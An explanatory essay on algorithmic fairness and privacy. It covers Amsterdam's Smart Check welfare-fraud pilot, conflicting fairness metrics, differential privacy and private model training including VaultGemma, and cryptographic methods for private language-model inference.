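A strict egalitarian, who thinks equality is good in itself, might see some good in the third row. Most egalitarians also care how well off people are, and it is hard to see how a Black patient benefits when a white patient's cancer is missed. Mittelstadt and colleagues instead propose setting a minimum for every group, such as finding at least 85% of cancers. This can reduce accuracy more than levelling down does, but the hospital can see what it gets in return.

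A loss to the better-served group is not levelling down if others gain from it. When the Kansas county dropped some white people from its list, it gave their places to others. Similarly, when the lender switches from Model 1 to Model 2, at least five men who would have repaid lose their loans, and at least five women who would have repaid gain them.

### Whose loan depends on the choice of model?

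Those five men might complain that nothing about them changed, and that an equally accurate model would have approved them. But the women whom Model 1 refused could also say that. If the lender had chosen Model 1 only because it trained that model first, the men had no special claim to it, and the smaller gap is at least a reason to choose Model 2.

The way the lender reduces the gap also matters. Rodolfa and colleagues used a different threshold for each group, so two people with the same score could get different decisions because of their race. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that a single threshold satisfies another idea of fairness, that everyone should meet the same standard. A lender that instead chooses between models can keep a single threshold. Black and colleagues argue that this is also safer under American law, because the lender considers race when comparing models but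 not when deciding on an applicant.

Choosing the fairer model still leaves individual decisions partly to chance. If a lender trains 100 equally accurate models and 50 of them would approve an applicant, it can't honestly tell her that the data show she is a bad risk. It could ask her for more information or have an employee review her application. Either would make the decision less arbitrary but take staff time, which a comparison of accuracy and approval rates leaves out.

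## What happened when Amsterdam tried to build a fair welfare-fraud model?

In 2023 Amsterdam used a fairness-adjusted model called Smart Check to screen real people applying for welfare, whereas researchers usually test such adjustments on old records. A caseworker there normally reads each application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit their home. According to a city adviser, more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city had begun designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of its investigations, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. Officials also hoped to spare people from debt, because anyone who receives too much in benefits has to pay it back.

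Most of the figures come from *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* by Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists. European privacy law prevented the city from giving them individual records, so the journalists wrote tests, and officials ran them and sent back the totals. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results, but the differences did not change the main findings.

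### The model and its labels

Smart Check gave each application a risk score based on 15 features, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. It flagged every application that scored above 0.56. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features such as postcodes that can stand in for them. It also chose a type of model that lets staff see which features raised a score. An employee still had to check whether a flagged application deserved investigation, so a flag alone did not reject anyone.

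The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. Caseworkers had decided which of these cases counted as "investigation-worthy", and the city admitted that this label was open to interpretation. If caseworkers had judged migrants more harshly, the model could learn to do the same. The cases were also unusual, because somebody had already chosen to investigate them. More than half were labelled investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people on benefits.

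### Choosing a measure of fairness

Lighthouse Reports published these results for the first version of the model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The first three rows suggest a bias against non-Dutch applicants, but the last row suggests the opposite, because the model's flags were more likely to be wrong for Dutch applicants.

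The city chose to equalize the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged (the second row). It reasoned that needless investigations do harm, so every group should face them at the same rate. It rejected the last row because it measures the efficiency of the predictions more than their overall effect on vulnerable groups.

The city measured wrongly flagged applicants as a share of everyone in their group, while the false positive rate counts only people whose applications did not deserve investigation. Dividing the second row by the third shows that these people made up about 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants. The base rates, meaning the shares that did deserve investigation, were therefore about 47% and 60%. If the city met its goal exactly and wrongly flagged 130 of every 1,000 people in each group, the false positive rate would be 130/530, or 25%, for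 Dutch applicants and 130/400, or 33%, for non-Dutch applicants. A non-Dutch applicant whose application did not deserve investigation would still be about 1.3 times as likely to be flagged as a Dutch applicant in the same position.

This difference would almost disappear if few applications deserved investigation. If the base rates were 6% and 8% and the same share of each group were wrongly flagged, one group's false positive rate would be only about 2% higher than the other's. So the choice between these two measures mattered much more in data full of suspicious cases than it would among ordinary applicants.

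### Reweighting the data

In 2022 the city tested the model on applications from the previous year, without consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women, as Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few governments do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

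To correct the bias by nationality, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose the data contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of whom deserved investigation, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of whom did. The city could count each of the 40 Western applicants who deserved investigation as 1.25 cases and each of the other 60 as 0.83. For non-Western applicants, it would count each of the 60 who deserved investigation as 0.83 and each of the other 40 as 1.25. Half of each group's weighted cases would then deserve investigation, so the model would be less likely to treat features common among non-Western applicants as signs of risk.

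After the adjustment, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants, as the city had wanted. Internal tests also suggested that it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city announced in the national Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

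But the difference in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. We should expect this if the difference in base rates was real. Flags on Dutch applicants were already wrong more often, and the new weights pushed the model towards flagging more of them on weaker evidence. If the difference in base rates came from caseworkers' prejudice, the new weights may have removed an error. The city's data could not be used to distinguish these explanations, because the training and test labels both came from the same kind of human judgement.

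Full-time parents also did worse after reweighting. Those with nothing wrong in their applications were already more likely than non-parents to be flagged, and the gap widened. The city later said that it had not included parenthood in its bias analysis. It had also not tried to correct the bias against men.

### The pilot

The pilot ran through the spring and summer of 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones, the reverse of the first test. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model mostly increased the number of investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at identifying applications that warranted investigation.

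The city's own account is more favorable. According to its research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. These accounts are hard to reconcile. Lighthouse Reports says the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two methods directly.

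The inconclusive finding on bias is easier to understand, because chance can produce a large gap in a pilot of this size. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. If the rate for women was 22% higher, the model would have wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. If the model wrongly flagged 30% of the men, the same ratio would mean 293 women and 240 men, a gap that would rarely arise by chance. Either way, the city could not show that the model was fair, which it had made a condition for continuing.

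### Separating the causes

The conflict between definitions of fairness explains why different measures favoured different groups in the first table, but not why the bias changed direction between the test and the pilot, or why the model flagged so many people.

The model harmed parents largely because the city did not test for bias against them. No theorem implies that making a model fairer to migrants must make it less fair to parents. The city could have included parents in its tests and looked for weights that treated both groups better, though it might not have found any. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that there is no obvious point at which to stop adding groups. A model that is fair to migrants on average can be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. Smaller groups also provide less data, which makes bias against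 them harder to detect.

The model probably flagged too many applications because its threshold was badly set. If half of the training cases deserved investigation, a score of 0.56 meant odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27. If only 7% of ordinary applications deserve it, the same evidence gives odds of 1.27 × 7/93, or 0.096, which is a risk of about 9%. This estimate is rough, because 7% is the share that caseworkers flagged and nobody knows how many they missed. But it shows that a threshold that looks strict in the training data can be very loose in practice. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold, though the model would then have missed more applications with errors.

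The reversal of the bias is the hardest part to explain. The city had checked its correction on applications from 2021 and 2022, and people who applied in 2023 may have differed in ways that affected their scores. Investigators may have judged applications differently once their decisions had consequences, or the correction may have fit the test data too closely. Some of the reversal may have been chance. A longer trial, with caseworkers and the model independently judging the same applications, could have narrowed these explanations. The project's manager wanted another 12 months of testing.

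### Does reducing one bias always increase another?

Lighthouse Reports compares the city's problem to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias by one definition "will always result in increased bias according to another definition", and presents this as mathematically guaranteed when base rates differ. This fairly describes what happened to the share of wrong flags in Amsterdam, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee it. The theorem on risk scores rules out making certain measures equal all at once, but it allows several unequal measures to become less unequal together.

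We can check this with the first model's figures. Suppose the city ignored a randomly chosen tenth of the flags on non-Dutch applicants. No gap on these measures would grow. The share of the remaining flags on these applicants that were wrong would stay at 33.33%, leaving that gap unchanged, and the other three gaps would shrink. The gap in false negative rates would shrink too, from about 15 percentage points to 9. This would still be a poor policy because it would treat people differently by nationality and miss about 35 applications that deserve investigation for every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants.

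A better model could do this without such waste. Suppose it makes 275 correct and 125 false flags per 1,000 Dutch applicants (base rate 47%), and 360 correct and 145 false flags per 1,000 non-Dutch applicants (base rate 60%). It makes more correct flags and fewer false ones in both groups than the first model.

| Gap between groups, in percentage points | First model | Ignoring a tenth of non-Dutch flags | Better model |
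|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 18.5 | 13.2 | 10.5 |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 4.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 13.6 | 12.7 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 6.3 | 6.3 | 2.5 |

Whether Amsterdam could have built this better model from 3,400 old cases is a practical question. The city might have had to collect more personal data to get more informative features, or it might have found a fairer model among others that were just as accurate.

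Three of the four measures can be equal for both groups at once. The share of a group wrongly flagged is the share flagged multiplied by the share of flags that are wrong. If the model flags 40% of each group and a third of the flags are wrong, it wrongly flags 13.3% of each group, whatever the base rates. The false positive rates would still differ, at about 25% for Dutch applicants and 33% for non-Dutch applicants. So the measure the city chose does not have to conflict with the one it rejected.

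### The decision to stop

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. The council later agreed. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte. It had hoped to save €2.4 million a year.

Some critics would have objected even to a model with no gaps between groups. In March 2022, the Participation Council, which represented benefit recipients and other residents, had told the city to stop. Its members thought processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city responded by removing some features, including age, but this did not address the complaint about privacy or the council's doubt that the model was needed. De Zwart suggested looking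 instead for people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

Stopping the pilot also had a downside, because the city returned to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, told reporters for the Pulitzer Center story that going back to them was also a decision. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, which had criticized the project, said the council had always considered the existing process discriminatory.

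In a later letter to the city council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Groot Wassink acknowledged that the city cannot entirely prevent human bias. He announced a trial that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. Unlike records of past suspicions, random checks could show how often each group's cases contain errors, but they also mean investigating people nobody had reason to suspect.

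## How far does differential privacy reconcile privacy with useful data?

Amsterdam might have needed more personal data to make Smart Check fairer, but residents already objected to how much the city was using. Researchers face a similar conflict whenever they study a population using sensitive records. In 2006, Cynthia Dwork and three other computer scientists proposed differential privacy as a way to manage it.

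### The definition

Suppose a health agency wants to publish the number of people with diabetes in a village. Take two datasets that are identical except that one includes a resident named Maria and the other doesn't. Two datasets that differ by one person in this way are *neighbouring datasets*. The agency adds some randomness to its analysis, so either dataset could lead to many different published results. The analysis M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible results,

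Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one person's data can make a result at most e<sup>ε</sup> times as likely (e is about 2.718), plus a small allowance δ.

A smaller epsilon (ε) gives stronger protection, and delta (δ) allows for rare failures. If both are zero, the results can't depend on the data at all, so they are perfectly private but useless. Delta has to be tiny, because an agency that published the full record of one randomly chosen resident would satisfy the definition with δ equal to one divided by the number of residents. Analysts therefore typically choose a smaller δ, as Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) note in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*.

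The definition holds against every attacker, no matter how much they already know or how much computing power they have. It is much stronger than the evidence for the hospital's system B, which had survived one test attack. But it covers only the effect of Maria's own data. If the agency finds that a certain diet leads to diabetes, an insurer who knows what Maria eats can draw conclusions about her even if she wasn't in the study.

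### Adding noise to a count

The standard way to publish a count privately is the *Laplace mechanism*:

1. Work out the *sensitivity*, the most that one person can change the answer. For a count, this is 1.
2. Draw a random number from the Laplace distribution, which has a peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. Its scale is the sensitivity divided by ε, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives 1/ε as the scale for counts.
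3. Add this number to the true count and publish the result.

To see why this works, suppose that 21 villagers have diabetes, including Maria, and that ε is 0.1. The probability of adding a number close to *x* is proportional to e<sup>−0.1|x|</sup>. To publish 25, the agency has to add 4 if Maria is in the data and 5 if she isn't. Adding 4 is e<sup>0.1</sup>, or about 1.1, times as likely as adding 5. The ratio is no larger for any other published number, because including Maria changes the distance from the true count by at most 1.

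The average size of the error equals the scale, so with ε at 0.1 the published count is wrong by 10 people on average. That is 0.001% of the population in a city of a million, too little to matter to anyone planning a clinic, but 20% in a village of 50. The agency might report that 7 villagers have diabetes, or it might report 35.

### What epsilon permits

The agency could publish a more accurate count for the village by raising ε. The table shows how much this would weaken the protection. The last two columns describe an attacker who knows the diabetes status of everyone in the village except Maria. Before publication, the attacker thinks she has a 50% chance of having diabetes in one column and a 1% chance in the other.

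| ε | Average error of a count | Largest change in the odds | Attacker's highest possible confidence, starting from 50% | The same, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 people | 1.1 times | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 1 person | 2.7 times | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 0.5 people | 7.4 times | 88% | 7% |
| 8 | 0.125 people | 2,981 times | 99.97% | 97% |

With ε at 8, rounding the published figure to the nearest whole number gives the exact count 98% of the time. The attacker can then subtract the people she knows about and learn whether Maria has diabetes. A company can truthfully call both the first and last rows differentially private, so the name means little without the value of ε.

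These figures are upper limits, and most attackers will learn less. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* that an ε of 1,000 gives no meaningful formal protection against someone trying to find out whether a person's data was used. Yet other researchers have found that values above 1,000 can still stop attackers from reconstructing the records themselves. A large ε may therefore protect people in practice, but without a mathematical guarantee.

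### Repeated use

If the agency answers the same question 100 times, with new noise each time and ε at 0.1, the errors largely cancel out. Anyone who averages the answers gets a figure that is wrong by only about one person. The definition accounts for this because the epsilons of separate answers add up, so the 100 answers together have an ε of 10.

An agency can set a limit on total ε in advance, called a *privacy budget*, and subtract the ε of each answer from it. Once the budget runs out, the agency has to stop answering questions about those people. Researchers who arrive later may get nothing, even if their questions are more important. A report on the accuracy of the early answers would leave this out.

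Answering more questions doesn't always increase the total privacy loss. If the agency publishes one count for each of 1,000 villages, each with an ε of 0.1, each person affects only one count, so the total ε is still 0.1.

### Too many accurate answers

No method can answer every question accurately and still protect everyone. Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved this in 2003, three years before differential privacy was defined. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the result.

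Suppose 100 villagers each voted for one of two candidates, Green or Brown. An attacker can tell the villagers apart by facts such as age and occupation, and wants to know how each voted. She asks how many villagers voted for Green in each possible group of them. Each answer may be wrong by up to 5. She then finds any list of 100 votes that is consistent with all the answers.

That list must be right about at least 80 villagers. Suppose it wrongly gives Brown the votes of 11 people who voted for Green. One of her questions was about exactly those 11 people. The true answer was 11, so the answer she received was at least 6. But her list implies an answer of 0, which is consistent only with answers of 5 or less, so she would have rejected it. The same argument works for people whose votes the list wrongly gives to Green. The list can contain at most 10 errors of each kind, or 20 in total.

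This attack needs 2<sup>100</sup> questions, more than anyone could ask. Dinur and Nissim found a practical version that works when the answers are more accurate. The attacker asks about randomly chosen groups, and the number of questions only has to be a modest multiple of the number of people. She then uses linear programming, a standard technique, to assign each person a number between 0 and 1 so that together the numbers fit the answers, and rounds each number to get that person's vote. This recovers most of the votes if the errors are well below the square root of the number of people, which is 1,000 in a city of a million.

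An error of 10 people, which protected Maria well in a single count, would therefore be far too small if the city answered a million questions about its residents. The theorem applies however the city produces its answers, so no new algorithm can avoid it. Cohen and colleagues describe Diffix, a family of commercial systems designed to prevent reconstruction with less noise than the theory suggests is necessary. Some of these researchers attacked Diffix and reconstructed data.

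The city can still answer fewer questions, answer them less accurately, or choose questions that reveal less. Counts of residents by age group, for example, reveal less because each person falls into only one group. But larger errors don't guarantee privacy. If the city deleted a random half of its records and answered from the rest, nobody could reconstruct the deleted half, but the answers could reveal everything about the other half.

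### What shifts the frontier

Within this limit, engineers can still get more accuracy for the same privacy, most simply by including more people. To keep the average error of a count to 2% of the population, a village of 50 needs an ε of 1, while a town of 500 needs only 0.1. Each person in the town gets stronger privacy, but the agency has to collect and secure ten times as many records.

A second way is better accounting. Adding up the epsilons overstates the risk, because it assumes that every answer happens to reveal as much as it can about the same person. In practice, some of the noise will point the other way. The online textbook chapter *Differential Privacy* describes a tighter bound. For *k* answers, each with privacy loss ε, the total is

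ε√(2*k* ln(1/δ)) + *k*ε(e<sup>ε</sup> − 1)

Suppose an agency answers 10,000 questions with an ε of 0.01 each. Simple addition gives a total ε of 100, which guarantees almost no privacy. With δ at one in a billion, the tighter formula gives 7.4. The agency has proved that its answers were more private than it knew, without changing them or their noise. It could therefore add less noise and still keep its original promise. This is close to a pure gain, because the only drawback is the small δ.

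But the reconstruction theorem still applies under tighter accounting. If the city of a million answered a million questions with a total ε of 1, this formula would give an average error of about 6,600 people per count, well above the 1,000 at which the practical attack stops working.

More computing power does little for a simple count, but it can make a large difference when engineers train a model.

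### Training a model privately

Developers train a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its *parameters*, the numbers that determine its output. For each training record, they calculate a *gradient*, a list of how much to change each parameter to improve the model's performance on that record. Ordinary training averages the gradients from a small batch of records and uses the average to adjust the parameters. An unusual record can have a very large gradient and leave a clear trace in the model.

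The usual private version is *differentially private stochastic gradient descent* (DP-SGD), which *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) says Google and Meta have both used. Each round has four steps:

1. Choose a random batch of records and calculate a separate gradient for each.
2. Shorten, or *clip*, any gradient longer than a fixed cap. With a cap of 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
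3. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise to every number in the sum, and divide by the size of the batch.
4. Use the result to update the parameters.

Clipping sets a known limit on how much any one record can change the result, just as one person can change a count by at most 1. An accounting program then combines the privacy loss from all the rounds.

More computing power helps because it allows larger batches, and the noise added to a batch's sum is divided by the batch size. Noise with a typical size of 1 shrinks to 0.01 with a batch of 100 and to 0.0001 with a batch of 10,000. But larger batches also use each person's record more often, which increases the privacy loss. Beyond some point, the extra noise needed to offset this cancels most of the benefit.

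Noise also degrades a larger model more. The cap applies to a record's whole gradient, but training adds noise to each parameter separately. A model with 100 times as many parameters therefore gets about 10 times as much noise overall, with no more signal from each record.

The guarantee also covers an attacker who has the model's parameters. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) argues that many companies let outsiders see only a model's outputs, so they lose accuracy to protect against an attack that nobody can carry out. A weaker guarantee could let such a company keep more accuracy, but its users would have to trust that nobody will steal or publish the parameters.

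### How much data and computing power?

McKenna and colleagues measured how these effects combine in language models. They trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 levels of noise, then used the results to predict how best to use a given amount of computing power. With 10<sup>22</sup> arithmetic operations, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, while the best ordinary one has about 10 billion. The best private model is usually at least 10 times smaller than the best ordinary one.

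Choosing model and batch sizes well reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 5 to 100 compared with less careful choices, with similar accuracy and privacy. Many developers were therefore far from the best achievable trade-off between computing power, accuracy and privacy, and could improve one without worsening the others.

Beyond a certain point, more computing power alone does little to improve a differentially private model. With data from 100 million people and an ε of 1, McKenna and colleagues found little benefit in going beyond about 10<sup>20</sup> operations, enough for a model with 114 million parameters. Models trained without differential privacy keep improving far beyond this. To keep improving a private one, developers also need data from more people or a larger ε. For a model with a billion parameters, McKenna and colleagues suggest data from a billion people, an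 ε of about 10 and 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

A later result reduces the computation needed to choose a learning rate, which sets the size of each update in training. Developers usually try many rates on a large model, but they would like to find the best one on a small model and reuse it. *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (Wang, Bu and Zhang, 2026) showed that the usual rule for reusing rates fails in private training, because the noise grows with the width of the model and overwhelms the signal. The paper's new rule keeps the ratio of noise to signal the same in the small and large models. In tests on image and language models, the reused rates worked at least as well as rates tuned separately for each model.

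### VaultGemma and the remaining gap

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters. It was then the largest openly available model that developers had trained privately from the start. SiliconANGLE's *Google’s VaultGemma sets new standards for privacy-preserving AI performance* (2025) reported that it made differential privacy possible "without any performance hit", under the heading "AI privacy without tradeoffs". Google's own technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives a very different picture:

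| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B (not private) | GPT-2 1.5B (not private, 2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

In a blog post also called *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) say that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. Some of the gap in the table may come from improvements in Gemma 3 that are unrelated to privacy, since VaultGemma uses Gemma 2's older design and data.

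The privacy gain is also real. Google gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million passages from its training data and checked whether it would continue with the next 50. It never did, even approximately, whereas every ordinary Gemma model reproduced some passages.

VaultGemma's ε is at most 2, far stricter than the 10 that McKenna and colleagues suggested for a model of this size. However, they suggested 10 for protecting a person, while VaultGemma's guarantee protects a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. Google trained the model for 100,000 rounds on batches of about 518,000 sequences, but the data contained so many sequences that each appeared in only about four rounds on average.

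If a company reports only ε, readers can't tell what unit of data the guarantee protects. Someone whose address appears in a single sequence has the full protection, but many people are mentioned in more than one. Google's data could also include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately. With an ε of 2 for each, seven copies add up to 14, which allows the odds to change by a factor of 1.2 million. Sinha and McKenna acknowledge that protecting each user would be better where developers can tell which data belongs to whom.

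The tests in the table also don't measure a loss of factual accuracy. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles and checked each claim against Wikipedia. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were supported, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B and 39.1% for GPT-2, which OpenAI trained before those Wikipedia articles existed. Gemma 2 2B, which has the same training data as VaultGemma but is about twice as large, scored 50.3%.

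They also fine-tuned an older model on new articles about AI. Without differential privacy, fine-tuning raised the share of supported claims from 32.9% to 37.7%. With an ε of 16, the share was 33.8%, and with an ε of 8 it was 31.6%, so the model seems to have learned almost nothing from the articles. It made false claims instead of leaving out the facts it had failed to learn.

Researchers often judge private models by *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text. Ramesh and colleagues found that the private models often had lower perplexity on the science articles than the ordinary model, even though they made more false claims. A developer who published only perplexity and ε could therefore report gains in both usefulness and privacy while the model became less truthful.

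In another experiment, they trained a small model on data that included 30 invented facts. Without privacy, it learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With an ε of 13 or less, it learned none, even those that appeared 60 times in each pass. The thresholds would probably differ with a larger dataset, but private training is meant to have this kind of effect, and the algorithm can't distinguish a rare but useful fact about chemistry from Maria's diagnosis.

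Many developers avoid most of this loss by training first on public data and applying differential privacy only during fine-tuning, which leaves the people in the public data unprotected.

### Small groups lose the most

An error of 10 people matters more in a village than in a city, and NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* list this effect on small groups as a hazard. Training a model with differential privacy has the same problem. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) trained a model to recognize handwritten digits after removing most of the examples of the digit 8.

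| | Accuracy on 8 (500 examples) | Accuracy on 2 (about 6,000 examples) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97% | 99% |
| Private training (ε = 6.2) | 77% | 98% |

Similarly, a model trained with differential privacy to identify gender from photographs lost more accuracy on darker-skinned faces, which were rare in its training data, than on lighter-skinned ones.

Clipping and noise both contribute to the loss of accuracy on the rare digit, 8. Early in training, its average gradient had a length of 12, compared with less than 3 for the other digits. If single records had gradients of these lengths, a cap of 1 would remove eleven twelfths of the rare digit's influence and less than two thirds of a common one's. Clipping alone lowered accuracy on the rare digit only to 93%, so most of the loss appeared only when noise was added. A typical batch of 256 images contained two or three 8s, too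 few for their signal to stand out from the noise.

Part of this loss follows from the definition. If one person can change the probability of a result by a factor of at most e<sup>ε</sup>, then *m* people can change it by at most e<sup>*m*ε</sup>. Suppose five patients in a dataset have a rare side effect and ε is 0.1. Together they can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.65. A study that reported the side effect 60% of the time with these patients would have to report it at least 36% of the time without them, so it can't reliably detect the side effect. With 100 such patients, the factor is about 22,000, so the limit hardly matters.

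The part of the accuracy gap between groups that comes from training methods is easier to reduce, but progress has been uneven. Demelius and colleagues tested private training on six datasets with an ε of 5. The gap grew significantly on four of them when they reused the settings that worked best for ordinary training. Choosing settings for private training raised overall accuracy on all six datasets and narrowed the gap on three. On the COMPAS data, it removed the extra gap between men and women. But each trial run uses the data again and leaks a little more information, which ε doesn't cover unless the developer counts it in the privacy budget.

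They also tested a method that scales all gradients by the same factor instead of shortening only the long ones, which preserves the direction of the average gradient. With carefully chosen settings, it narrowed the accuracy gap relative to standard private training on only two of the six datasets. Other researchers have proposed a separate cap on gradient length for each group, but this requires the developer to know each person's group.

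Giving up private training could leave the same groups exposed. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov cite evidence that attacks on ordinary models reveal more about people from underrepresented groups, whose records stand out. Private training reduces this risk, though not necessarily equally for everyone. *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) describes a variant that makes the remaining risk more equal. On two image datasets, standard private training lowered accuracy by about 2%, and the variant by about a further 2%.

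## Do encryption, federated learning and synthetic data remove the conflict over privacy?

Differential privacy limits what a published result reveals about each person, but somebody usually has to hold the raw records to calculate that result. People who hand over data can therefore worry both about who sees their records during the calculation and about what others can learn from the result. A tool that solves one of these problems may do nothing about the other.

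### A sum of secret numbers

Suppose three hospitals want to know how many of their patients in total have had a rare side effect. Their counts are 12, 7 and 23, but no hospital wants to show its count to anyone else. They can use *secure multiparty computation*, which lets several parties calculate something from their combined data while "revealing only the prescribed outputs" (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026, *EncFormer*).

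1. Each hospital splits its count into three *shares* that add up to it, ignoring thousands (so 2,012 counts as 12). It picks two shares at random from 0 to 999 and chooses the third to make the total right.
2. It keeps one share and sends one to each of the other hospitals.
3. Each hospital adds up the three shares it now holds and announces the result.
4. The three announced numbers add up to the total.

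| | Held by A | Held by B | Held by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of A's count (12) | 437 | 801 | 774 |
| Shares of B's count (7) | 295 | 620 | 92 |
| Shares of C's count (23) | 868 | 114 | 41 |
| Announced, ignoring thousands | 600 | 535 | 907 |

The announced numbers add up to 2,042, so the total is 42. Hospital B received 801 from A but learns nothing about A's count from it, because A was equally likely to send any number from 0 to 999 whatever its count was. The method takes only a few messages, and the hospitals don't have to trust a central office with their counts. For a simple sum, this comes close to removing the tradeoff between getting the total and keeping the counts secret.

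However, the total reveals as much as it would if a central office had calculated it. If A and C share their counts, they can subtract 12 and 23 from 42 to get B's count. Like the village's diabetes count, an exact total can also expose a single patient, so protecting her still requires adding noise. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position*, call the two kinds of protection "orthogonal".

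### Running a language model on an encrypted prompt

Someone who asks a chatbot about her illness may want an answer without letting the company read her question. She could split the question into random shares and send them to computers run by different organizations. But the computers have to exchange messages whenever they multiply two secret numbers, and running a language model requires a great many such multiplications. The protection also fails if the organizations combine their shares.

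*Homomorphic encryption* lets a single server calculate with numbers it can't read. In a toy version, a user who wants to add 12 and 7 disguises them by adding the secret numbers 500 and 300. The server adds 512 and 307 and returns 819, and the user subtracts 800 to get 19. Real schemes also allow multiplication, but the server can multiply the encrypted numbers only so many times before it has to refresh them, which is slow.

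Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...*, ran an eight-billion-parameter model this way. The server can see the length of the prompt but not its content or the answer. Processing a 128-token prompt once took 366 seconds on an NVIDIA H100 chip, 4.5 times faster than an earlier design on the same chip. Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, had the server generate text without help from the user. With GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards, each new token took 544 seconds, down from 4,715 before their improvements.

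*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 62 such systems and estimated the overhead of the main methods for a model with 70 billion parameters. Without encryption, a model of that size takes tens of milliseconds per token.

| Method | Time per token | Data sent per token | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
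| Shares between two parties, using keys from a helper | 2 minutes | 58 GB | Leaves out the time needed to prepare and send the keys |
| Shares among three servers | 27 minutes | 21 GB | The servers must not collude |
| Encryption combined with shares | 2.3 hours | 18 GB | Runs on ordinary processors |
| Homomorphic encryption alone | 7.6 minutes | Not given | Handles 32 requests together; one alone takes about 4 hours |

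The first method looks fastest partly because its two-minute figure excludes the time needed to send the keys. The helper has to supply about 1.4 terabytes of them, which takes about 20 minutes even over a fast local network, so reporting only the two minutes hides most of the delay. Reporting differences like this are so common that Das and colleagues found only one directly comparable pair among the 1,891 possible pairs of systems. Better cryptography contributed to the improvements in 49 of the 62 papers, but it was never the only cause of a headline speedup. The largest model anyone had run under conventional protection had 13 billion parameters, a record that had stood since 2024.

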